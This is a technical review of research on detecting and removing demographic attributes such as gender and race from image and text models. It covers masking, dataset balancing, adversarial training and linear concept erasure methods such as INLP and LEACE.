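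Some of that fifth is what the network is supposed to recognise, and the network cannot tag "horse" if the horse has been blacked out. Apart from people, the objects that the method damaged most often were giraffes, trains, elephants, buses and horses. The researchers suspect that this is because people ride them or stand right next to them. Other pixels help indirectly. A small blurred object in someone's hand is much easier to identify as a tennis racket when the court is visible, but the court is also a hint about gender. The same problem arose with the kitchen and cooking, and here it affects thousands of scenes.

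Meister and colleagues show that the cues exist but do not claim that they are harmful. A network trained for another task may never learn them, and learning them would not necessarily harm anyone. Some of the differences reflect real history, and Meister and colleagues would let the people who build a dataset and the communities it affects decide together which ones are acceptable.

They also doubt that a "gender classifier" predicts gender in any meaningful sense. Its output might instead represent "the gender expression of the person most likely to be holding an umbrella". A developer who removes every feature such a classifier responds to will therefore sometimes remove features that represent objects, such as umbrellas.

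### Race in X-rays

A person can look at the results for photographs and make sense of the grass, but can't do the same for the chest X-rays from the previous section. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues trained ordinary networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social category and warn against confusing it with ancestry.

The networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays, and 0.91 to 0.98 when tested on chest X-rays from a different hospital. The AUCs for distinguishing Black from White patients were 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, 0.91 on neck X-rays, 0.87 on hand X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

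The researchers then tested explanations that a doctor might suggest. Body-mass index was one of the weakest. Breast density and age together predicted race with an AUC of 0.61, well below the 0.81 from the mammograms themselves. The patients' recorded diagnoses gave 0.61 at best, and the networks did just as well on patients whose X-rays showed nothing wrong. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers capped the brightest pixels, where bone shows up. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95, though the researchers acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible. Age, sex, disease and build combined gave 0.65. After training on X-rays in which diseases were equally common in each group, the AUC was 0.75, which fits less well with the other results.

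The researchers then degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse structure of an image and removes the fine texture, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on coarse structure alone did well until the X-rays were visibly blurred, and those trained on fine texture alone did well even when the team's radiologists could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the images were shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels, and some signal remained at 4 by 4.

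Noise and blur lowered performance more, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80 for noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred ones. But *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the same study, explains that only the test images had noise or blur added. The network had trained on clean images, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar pictures rather than lost information. Meister and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining after every alteration.

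Banerjee and her co-authors also divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares and retrained. Blanking out any one square left the AUC for telling White patients from all others at 0.90 or 0.91. When they kept only one square, the AUC was 0.87 or 0.88 for those in the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row, 0.75 for the bottom corners and 0.60 for the bottom centre. Removing the racial signal from these X-rays would therefore mean removing nearly the whole image. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that making medical models "colorblind" could be impossible, and recommended checking the models' results for each group instead.

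### What the signal might be

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each of 298,827 X-rays to the share of its pixels in each shade of grey, the X-ray equivalent of Meister's average colours. From these counts, a classifier could tell Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77. But on X-rays from one model of scanner, a network given only these counts reached 0.75 when the researchers held the machine's voltage fixed, and fell below 0.5 when they also restricted the exposure. A network given the full images scored 0.99 in every case. The shades of grey therefore carry some of the signal, and the machine's settings affect it, but neither accounts for most of it.

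Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, also found that technical settings influence how networks predict race, and traced part of this influence to biases in the original hospital data. Adjusting for these settings made a disease model less likely to miss disease in some groups of patients, and did not require knowing any patient's race. This is one of the more hopeful results in this area because the adjustment uses settings that a hospital can look up.

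*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) generated X-rays that a race classifier would score higher or lower for "Black", so that experts could see what changed. A more visible skeleton raised the score, while a larger upper lung and a higher collarbone lowered it. The experts thought that the collarbone might reflect how the patient was positioned, since sick patients are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. But in that case a higher collarbone should have raised the score, so the experts could not explain the cue.

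*RadDiff* (2026) uses AI to describe in words how two sets of X-rays differ. It compares X-rays of White and Asian patients and attributes race prediction largely to causes outside the body, such as how staff took the image.

The best evidence that "race" may be a mix of other factors comes from ultrasound videos of the heart. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on videos from one hospital system and tested them on videos from another. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85 but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71. Predicting whether patients were White or non-White from a list of their other illnesses, without any video, gave an AUC of 0.62.

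They then deliberately skewed the training data. When White and non-White patients had the same mix of men and women, the AUC for race was 0.57. It rose to about 0.84 as they made the White patients increasingly male and the non-White patients increasingly female, because the network could predict race by detecting sex. Skewing race in the training data for a sex classifier had almost no effect.

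Duffy and colleagues say their result may not extend to other kinds of scan. In chest X-rays, Gichoya and colleagues found that age, sex, disease and build combined were far too weak to explain how networks predict race. But if a network does predict race from sex, heart failure and the make of the scanner, it has no separate "race feature" to delete, and deleting the information it uses would remove some of what a cardiologist wants to know.

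### Models trained on images and reports

Many newer medical systems are foundation models, large reusable models like DINOv3. Some, called vision-language models, learn from images and text together. Foundation models aren't trained on labels for particular diseases, which may be biased, so one might hope that they carry less demographic information.

In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports about them. On 480 X-rays balanced by sex, age and race, a linear probe on the model's features recognised women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists shown the same X-rays did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race.

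CheXzero also missed illness more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and these gaps were larger than those of radiologists. Yang and colleagues suggest that the encoded information could explain the gaps, but the experiment by Glocker and colleagues showed that a probe alone cannot establish this.

More recent evidence makes the link look weaker still. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 117 chest X-ray classifiers on top of nine public models, including several vision-language ones. Within each of two hospitals, none of the classifiers ranked ill above healthy patients significantly better for one racial group than for another. But false alarm rates differed between groups when every group had the same cutoff. In one hospital the difference was significant for 107 classifiers, with a median of 12 extra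 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition. In the other it was significant for 54, with a median of 6.

The researchers found the same pattern when they trained their own models on racially balanced data, and even in a network with random weights. A gap that appears in an untrained network can hardly come from what it learned about race. The gap still harms patients, but deleting racial cues may be the wrong way to help them.

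### Masks, crops and distortions

Chest X-rays are a good place to try editing the image, because doctors mostly care about the lungs and heart, so the rest could be removed. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a disease classifier on each of several versions of X-rays from a Boston hospital. One version blacked out everything outside the lungs except a margin around them, and another cropped the X-ray to a box around the lungs. They probed each classifier for race and ran all their tests on X-rays from both Boston and Stanford.

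| Version | Race AUC, Boston | Race AUC, Stanford | Disease AUC, Boston | Disease AUC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Lungs only | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropped to a box | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |

Cropping lowered the race AUC at Stanford and barely affected diagnosis, which Sutariya and Petersen consider encouraging. More caution is warranted because in Boston neither cropping nor masking everything except the lungs made much difference to how well race could be predicted. The probe was trained only on Boston patients, so the drop at Stanford may mean that the cues it learned transfer less well after cropping, and not that the classifier encodes less about race. With cropping, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford but rose slightly in Boston. Masking did not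 change the gap at Stanford and made diagnosis there clearly worse.

Even without masking, the race AUC was only 0.64, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 for the disease detector that Banerjee and colleagues probed. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the patients and racial groups differ. But Sutariya and Petersen had also taken several precautions, such as using only frontal views, one X-ray per patient, and a test set with similar numbers of each disease in each group. These precautions may have lowered the race AUC more than the masks did.

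Another option is to distort the whole image instead of covering part of it. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and bent them as a fisheye lens would. They wanted to make demographic cues harder for a network to learn while keeping disease recognisable. Differences in error rates fell by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes, and the networks encoded less demographic information. The method is easy to try because it needs no group labels, but it leaves most of the differences in place.

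For edited images, premise 3 fails in practice. The background already contained the signal before the person was covered. While the person is visible, a network has little need of the skateboard or the size of the figure. Once the person is covered, the network learns the next best cue, and removing that cue exposes another. In COCO, the network did little better than chance only on greyscale thumbnails of 28 by 28 pixels, in which the shapes conveyed little. The X-rays had to become nearly useless to a radiologist before race was hard to predict. A developer may have good privacy reasons to blur the faces in a dataset, but a network trained on the blurred images can still tell most of the women from the men.

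## Balancing the data and training the model to hide the attribute

A developer can change the training instead of editing the photographs. One way is to balance the data so that no label appears with men more often than with women. Another is to penalise the network whenever a second network can predict gender from the first one's representation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried both on the same kind of network in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*.

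### Measuring what a model adds

In COCO, photographs with plates show women more often than men. Someone who knows only that a photograph is labeled "plate" can therefore guess the person's gender slightly better than chance, and even a perfect classifier's output would reveal this much. Wang and colleagues wanted to separate what the correct labels reveal about gender from what the model adds.

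They began with dataset leakage. They trained a probe to guess gender from a photograph's correct labels, without seeing the photograph, and counted how often it was right:

λ_D = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(Yᵢ) = gᵢ]

Here f is the probe, Yᵢ the list of correct labels for photograph i, gᵢ the recorded gender and N the number of photographs. The bracket is 1 when the probe's guess is right and 0 otherwise. The probe's data had equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

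Model leakage, λ_M, is the same calculation with the model's predictions in place of the correct labels. Comparing the two directly would be too kind to a poor model, because random mistakes hide some of the information about gender. The researchers therefore flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the model's predictions, and ran the probe on those. Bias amplification is the difference at the same accuracy a:

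Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

A ResNet-50 trained to recognise the objects in COCO has an F1 of 53.8 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of predicted objects that are really there with the share of real objects that the network finds.) The probe's accuracy at predicting gender is 67.7% from the correct labels and 60.5% when those labels are degraded to the same F1. From the network's predictions, its accuracy is 70.5%, an amplification of about 10 points over the degraded labels.

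One weakness of this measure is that the probe for model leakage received the network's graded scores, while the probe for dataset leakage received only a yes or no for each object. A score of 0.4 for "handbag" is a hint about the attribute even if the network's final prediction is "no handbag", so some of the 10 points may come from the richer input. This matters less when comparing one model with another.

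### Why balancing achieves so little

To balance the data, Wang and colleagues discarded photographs until every label appeared about equally often with men and with women. This was easy in imSitu, a collection of photographs of people doing things, each labeled with a single verb. A COCO photograph has many labels, so removing it to balance one label can unbalance another. The closest they got in COCO was a ratio of 1.08 to 1 between men and women.

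| Training data | Pictures | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Leakage expected at the model's accuracy | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| imSitu, all | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 | 33.9 |

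After balancing, the correct labels reveal almost nothing about gender, but the models' predictions still reveal it. In COCO, model leakage fell by 7 points, but the leakage expected from random mistakes fell by about as much, so amplification stayed about the same. In imSitu, model leakage hardly changed. Less strict balancing did no better, with amplification staying between 9.7 and 10.3 points in COCO and falling only to 19.7 in imSitu. The networks also became less accurate, at least partly because they were trained on fewer images.

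The researchers' explanation is that a developer can balance only what somebody has labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures but are not labelled. A network may then learn that a child is a sign of cooking. If, among people who are not cooking, 15% of the women and 5% of the men have a child beside them, a network that relies on this sign will wrongly tag women as cooking at three times the rate of men. Having equal numbers of men and women who are cooking does not prevent this. A developer who noticed could label the children and balance them too, but COCO's object labels do not cover the sports fields, poses and colours that Meister and colleagues found to be signs of gender.

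Balancing is more likely to work when the misleading feature is itself labelled. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared many remedies with an ordinary network whose training settings they had carefully tuned. One remedy was resampling, which evens out how often training uses each kind of picture. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pictured against labelled land or water backgrounds, resampling raised the equalized odds score from 67 to 91 out of 100, although the gap in overall accuracy between the two backgrounds widened by about 2 points. On six datasets about people, the same score changed by about 5 points at most, and it fell on three of them. Tan and colleagues suspect that correlations with a background are easier to fix than differences between social groups, and they advise against using datasets like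 Waterbirds to judge fairness methods.

### A contest between two networks

Adversarial training does not require anyone to list the cues. The developer attaches a probe to the network's representation and trains the two together, with opposite aims. The probe is now called the adversary, and it tries to predict gender. The network tries to recognise objects while making the adversary fail. In symbols,

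the adversary minimises L_adv,

the network minimises L_task − w · L_adv,

where L_task is the network's loss on its real job, L_adv is the adversary's loss on gender, and w sets how much hiding gender matters. One training step goes like this:

1. The training program picks a batch of photographs, with as many men as women.
2. The network computes a representation for each and predicts the objects. The adversary guesses the gender from the representation.
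3. The program adjusts the adversary's weights to make its guesses better, leaving the network alone.
4. The program adjusts the network's weights to lower L_task − w · L_adv, leaving the adversary alone.

Suppose that in step 4 the network's task loss is 0.50 and the adversary gives the correct gender a probability of 80%, for a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.22. With w = 1, the network's total loss is 0.50 − 0.22 = 0.28. A change to the network's weights would lower the adversary's probability to 50%, raising its loss to 0.69, but would also raise the task loss to 0.55. The total would drop to −0.14, so training favours the change. With w = 0.1, the same change would raise the total from 0.478 to 0.481, so training would not favour it. The developer's choice of w therefore determines how much task accuracy the network gives up to hide gender.

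Wang and colleagues first trained the object classifier and the adversary separately, so that the adversary was already competent when the contest began. They tried attaching it in several places. One version worked on the picture itself, which is the pixel-deleting method that Meister and colleagues later examined. The best results came from attaching the adversary to the last block of layers:

| Method | COCO amplification | COCO F1 | imSitu amplification | imSitu F1 |
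|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.9 | 53.8 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| Faces blacked out | 9.3 | 51.8 | 19.8 | 37.3 |
| People covered by a rectangle | 5.3 | 41.8 | 10.1 | 22.8 |
| Adversary on the picture | 8.0 | 52.8 | 15.5 | 36.9 |
| Adversary on the last block | 4.6 | 52.5 | 6.6 | 37.9 |
| Balanced data, adversary on the last block | 2.5 | 39.0 | 4.6 | 30.4 |

Amplification fell by more than 53% in COCO and 67% in imSitu when the adversary was on the last block, while F1 fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points. Covering people with a rectangle reduced amplification less and lowered accuracy far more. The researchers also tried adding random noise to the representation, which hides gender and everything else. Adversarial training was the only method that consistently gave a better trade-off than noise. No single kind of object or activity accounted for most of the loss in accuracy.

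These results are good but easy to overstate. In COCO, the probe's accuracy at guessing gender from the network's predictions fell from 70.5% to 64.9%, still well above 50%. Most of the remainder comes from the task itself, since correctly recognising objects such as plates will always reveal some information about gender. The probe also used only the predictions, so the experiment does not show that gender was gone from the 2,048-number representation behind them. This matters to anyone who reuses that representation for another purpose. Adversarial training may also have hidden drawbacks. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, a comparison by a different team, found that it blurred the boundaries between the classes the network was supposed to distinguish.

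### Why a beaten adversary proves little

The attribute can still be present even when the adversary does no better than guessing. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed this with tweets, and later research on images has repeatedly run into the same problem.

Elazar and Goldberg's network predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the protected attribute was the writer's race, inferred largely from dialect. Both were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without an adversary, a probe predicted race correctly from the representation 64.5% of the time. During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there, and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new probe of the same design on the same tweets. It reached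 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. In a second dataset, where the attribute was gender, adversarial training lowered a new probe's accuracy only from 60.1% to 58.5%.

The adversary and the fresh probe differ only in what they are up against. The adversary has to keep up with a representation that changes at every step, while the fresh probe can take its time with one that stands still. At any moment,

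loss of the current adversary ≥ loss of the best possible adversary.

Hiding race requires that even the best possible adversary predict it poorly. But training rewards the network for making the current adversary predict it poorly, and the network can do that by encoding the information in a form that this adversary is bad at detecting. A low score for the adversary therefore tends to overstate how much information about race has been removed.

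Rare words may partly explain why probes could still detect race. Tweets in which probes reliably detected it contained rarer words than other tweets, and the network may have seen those words too few times to learn to hide their link to race. Overfitting does not seem to explain the result, because fresh probes also detected race in the tweets the network trained on, where an overfitted network should have hidden it.

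To remove more of the information, Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Using five adversaries reduced a newly trained probe's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn its main task at all. Raising the penalty weight to 5 also prevented it from learning the task, and its predictions of the tweets' mood were no better than chance. Larger adversaries helped with some attributes but not others, and no setting removed the information completely in every case.

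In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test, training about 3,000 models. They used handwritten digits on red or blue backgrounds instead of photographs of people. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and the background colour stood in for the protected attribute. This let them set the correlation between colour and label exactly. They also used a table of census data, with age as the protected attribute.

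In one experiment, an adversarial method called LAFTR made a network's predictions fairer and more accurate without hiding the background colour of the images. In the training data, 10% of the even digits and 90% of the odd ones had a blue background, but colour and label were unrelated in the test data. A plain network got 81% of the digits right, and its share of "even" predictions differed by 35 points between the two colours. LAFTR, with the same type of network, got 92% right and cut the difference to 15 points. Yet a fresh classifier could identify the background colour from LAFTR's representation 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the plain network. Each figure is the best from several settings, so they may not all describe the same trained model.

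Reddy and colleagues suspect that such methods work mainly because their losses give the groups equal weight. Removal went better on the census data, where age was one of 112 inputs. When the groups were equally common, a new classifier could correctly tell whether someone belonged to a given age group 66% of the time from the plain network's representation, and 52% to 60% of the time from those of LAFTR's variants. A background colour fills most of a picture, which probably makes it much harder to remove. In this respect, gender in a photograph of a person seems more like the background colour than like age in the census data.

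The study also found that training can be unstable. The results of almost every method depended on the random numbers it started from, though LAFTR's varied less than most. The researchers dropped another adversarial method because it remained very unstable even after an extensive search for better settings.

### The same contest over a frozen model

Few developers can afford to retrain a large vision-language model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two equally long lists of numbers and measures how well they match by the angle between them. It can therefore classify pictures without further training. A user writes captions such as "photo of a doctor" and "photo of a nurse", and CLIP picks the one closer to the picture. If "doctor" lies closer to pictures of men, every application built on CLIP may inherit that bias.

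Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, left CLIP frozen and learned a correction to add to its output:

new representation = h + R(h)

Here h is CLIP's representation of a picture and R is a single linear transformation, so each number in the correction is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, plus perhaps a constant. The researchers first trained a classifier to predict race, gender and age from CLIP's representations of 86,700 cropped faces. They then froze this classifier too and used it as the adversary while training R to minimise

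L = L_change + L_confidence − 0.0001 · L_classifier.

L_change measures how far the new representation is from the old one, and keeps the correction small so that CLIP's captions still match. L_classifier is the classifier's loss, which has a minus sign so that training increases it. L_confidence is the sum, over race, gender and age, of the highest probability the classifier gives to any answer. Without this term, R learned to make the classifier confidently wrong, so that it predicted "woman" for men, for example. This doesn't hide the attribute, because anyone who notices can reverse the answers.

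To measure the effect, Seth and colleagues looked at which pictures matched a caption. A group's skew is the logarithm of the ratio between its share of the matches and its share of all the pictures, so zero means that the group is neither over- nor under-represented. For flattering captions and cropped faces, the average skew towards the favoured gender fell from 0.29 (about 34% over-represented) to 0.19 (about 21%). For age, the skew fell from 0.36 to 0.10. The correction also changed what a CLIP-based object detector found in a picture of medical staff. Before the correction, it labelled the woman only as a "nurse", but afterwards it found both the men and the women for "doctor" as well as for "nurse".

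When the researchers handled the attributes together, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 58.1% to 55.8%, a fairly small drop. When they trained a separate correction for each attribute and applied them one after another, accuracy fell to 44.4%.

The gains were much smaller on photographs of people in a setting such as an office or garden. There, the skew by race for flattering captions stayed at 0.16, and the skew by gender fell only from 0.09 to 0.07. The correction was trained on cropped faces, so it may have missed cues in clothes and surroundings. On one larger version of CLIP, the skew by age got slightly worse. On FLAVA, another vision-language model, the skew by race for flattering captions on cropped faces rose from 0.31 to 0.37, and the favoured group changed from Middle Eastern to East Asian people.

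Accuracy also fell for images of people. In CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the error rate for the category "man" rose from 45% to 71%. Seth and colleagues take this as proof that the correction targets the right features, and it does suggest that. But a correction that stops a hiring tool from favouring men would also make a photo-description tool for blind users less accurate.

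Freezing the adversary avoids the instability of training the classifier and the correction together, which did not converge when the researchers tried it. But R then has to fool only one fixed classifier, and given Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, that is weak evidence of removal. Seth and colleagues support their claim with plots in which the groups overlap more than before, and with heat maps that move from a doctor's face to the stethoscope. They do not report how well a newly trained probe can predict the attribute from the corrected representations.

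### Tests on newer models

Researchers still build adversaries into new systems. *FairEnc* (2026), a vision-language model for detecting the eye disease glaucoma, has one adversary with a separate output for each protected attribute. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) used adversarial training on a foundation model's representations of CT scans. Two scores for how well linear probes could predict patients' sex fell to 0.647 and 0.669, and error rates for predicting lung cancer became more equal between groups. These scores still suggest better-than-chance prediction, and a more flexible probe might recover more, although the paper describes the removal as effective. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) similarly found that a stronger adversary usually left less of the attribute in the representations of age-prediction models, but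 a newly trained linear probe could still recover a considerable amount.

The comparison by Tan and colleagues shows most clearly how adversarial training affects each group. They tuned LAFTR separately for each of their seven image datasets and averaged five runs. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose for both groups on three datasets and fell for both on one. On the other three, accuracy fell for the group that was already worse off and rose for the better-off group.

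The best case was predicting whether a person's face is visible, where accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.7% and the gap between men and women narrowed from 4.3 to 2.8 points. The worst was detecting malignant skin lesions, where the gap between younger and older patients widened from 4.1 to 6.2 points. Randomly distorting the training pictures, a standard technique that doesn't use group information, helped both groups on all seven datasets but widened the gap between them on five.

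Some newer methods try to hide the attribute without an adversary. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, divide the representation into two parts during training and let the classifier use only one of them. For each number j in the representation they compute

bⱼ = Vⱼ(group) / (Vⱼ(label) + Vⱼ(group)),

where Vⱼ(label) is how much the number varies among pictures with the same label and Vⱼ(group) how much it varies among people in the same group. A number that varies by 2 within labels and by 6 within groups gets 6/8 = 0.75. Anything above 0.5 goes to the classifier, because such a number follows the label more closely than the group. A further penalty directly measures the statistical dependence between the classifier's part and the attribute, so there is no second network to keep up with. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that a small enough dependence keeps the classifier's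 average scores similar across groups. This guarantee concerns the averages, though, and does not rule out a probe that can still tell the groups apart.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested removal itself more strictly in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* Their paper replaces the earlier one by Petersen and colleagues and adds experiments on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. For the X-rays, they compared adversarial training with two other ways of matching the groups' representations. They judged each method by training five kinds of new probe, from a linear one to small neural networks, on held-out data. They conclude that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information.

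In many earlier papers, training a model to hide an attribute made it fairer. When illness is more common in one group, completely removing the attribute would force unequal error rates, so those models probably became fairer because the removal was incomplete. If so, an adversary can be useful for mildly limiting how strongly a network encodes an attribute. Developers who use one this way should choose its weight by checking the error rates in each group, since the adversary's score is a poor measure of both fairness and removal.

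## Erasing the attribute from a finished model's embeddings

Some methods, like Seth and colleagues' correction for CLIP, edit a model's embeddings without changing its weights. They apply a fixed formula to each photograph's embedding, and every later classifier receives only the edited version. Working out the formula requires a sample of photographs with group labels, but later photographs usually don't need labels. The methods below rely more on geometry and statistics than the CLIP correction does, and several come with proofs.

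Researchers developed most of these erasure methods on text. The formulas work on any list of numbers, so a developer can apply them unchanged to image embeddings, but far fewer experiments have tested how well they work on images.

### Deleting directions

A direction in a representation is a list of weights w, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The weighted sum w·x measures how far a representation x extends along that direction. To delete the direction, a program computes

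x′ = x − (w·x)w.

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the weighted sum is 2, so x′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum of the new numbers is 0. A classifier that relied on exactly these weights now gives everyone the same score.

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used this method on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. They computed a gender direction from the differences between hand-picked pairs such as "he" and "she". Directions found this way miss much of the gender information. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) deleted ten directions derived from such pairs, and a linear classifier could still tell stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones 80.7% of the time.

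Their alternative, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), learns the directions from data:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representations.
2. Delete the direction given by the classifier's weights from every representation.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and delete its direction too.
4. Continue until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common group.

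Ten rounds of INLP lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 54.4%, and 35 rounds lowered it to 49.3%, which is chance. But a small neural network could still predict the words' gender association with 85.0% accuracy. Another nonlinear classifier did no better than chance on the same words, so testing with that one alone would have suggested that the gender information was gone.

INLP can also delete far more than it needs to. Suppose a representation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, with variances 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. Two equally common groups have averages that differ by 1 in x₁ and not at all in x₂. If the numbers follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, the best linear classifier uses x₁ − x₂, because subtracting x₂ cancels some of the variation in x₁ that is unrelated to the group. INLP deletes that direction. The group averages still differ by 0.5 in each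 number, so a second classifier can still predict the group better than chance, and INLP deletes the only remaining direction. This erases the whole representation, although deleting x₁ alone would have made the group averages equal.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed deleting the direction from one group's average to the other's. On word embeddings, doing this once hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also disturbed the rest of the embeddings less, since randomly chosen words kept more of their nearest neighbours than they did after INLP.

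### LEACE and the smallest sufficient edit

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that embeddings are protected against linear predictors of an attribute exactly when every group has the same average embedding. This protection, called linear guardedness, means that no linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error and the log loss used to train most classifiers are both convex.

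The main step of the proof is that, because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least as large as it would be if everyone in that group had the group's average representation. If both groups have the same average, this substitution would make the predictor give everyone the same answer, so the predictor cannot beat a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear predictor beats a constant guess on log loss.

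Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, as measured by the mean squared change. It has four steps:

1. From a sample with group labels, compute the average representation μ, the covariance matrix Σ (which records how each pair of numbers varies together) and the list c of each number's covariance with the group label.
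2. "Whiten" the representations, which means transforming them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two numbers correlate.
3. Delete the direction in which the whitened group averages differ.
4. Undo the whitening.

For two groups, these steps combine into one formula:

r(x) = x − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

In the toy representation, let μ be zero. Then Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and c = (0.25, 0), because the averages differ by 1 in x₁ and each group makes up half the data (1 × ½ × ½ = 0.25). The inverse Σ⁻¹ is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], which gives

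cᵀΣ⁻¹x = 0.25(x₁ − x₂) and cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 0.0625,

r(x) = (x₁, x₂) − (x₁ − x₂, 0) = (x₂, x₂).

LEACE has replaced the first number with the best linear guess of it from the second number, x₂. A linear predictor cannot use this guess to predict the group, because x₂ has the same average in both groups. The point (3, 2) becomes (2, 2), whereas deleting the first number would give (0, 2). Averaged over all the data, the squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for plain deletion.

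If a developer knows every person's group, a still smaller edit makes the group averages equal by shifting each group by the gap between its average and the overall average. In the toy representation, x₁ moves by 0.5 for everyone, for a mean squared change of 0.25. But this version needs a group label for every new photograph.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the language model BERT's representations of short biographies of people in 28 professions. After LEACE deleted one direction, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance. The typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. However, when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened to 0.158, undoing about two thirds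 of the improvement. This is a problem for anyone who trains a new classifier on a frozen vision model's representations.

### Losing more than the attribute

Even the smallest edit that erases the attribute can remove useful information. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give the example of software that screens CVs. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so erasing gender may also erase part of what identifies a person's profession.

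Erasing an attribute tends to reduce accuracy more when the attribute is more strongly associated with the label. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to erase race, inferred from dialect, from representations of tweets, and then predicted whether each tweet was happy or sad. When race and mood were unrelated, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When Black writers had written 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, it fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that drop may come from losing race as a clue to mood, but 67% is also well below the 76% reached before erasure when race and mood were unrelated.

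How much erasure damages a model also depends on the method. When used to erase parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 of 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by guessing. Belrose and colleagues also erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, and measured its error in predicting text, in bits per byte. The error was 0.69 both with no edit and after deleting randomly chosen directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with a method that deletes directions without allowing for correlations between dimensions. A researcher using only that last method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

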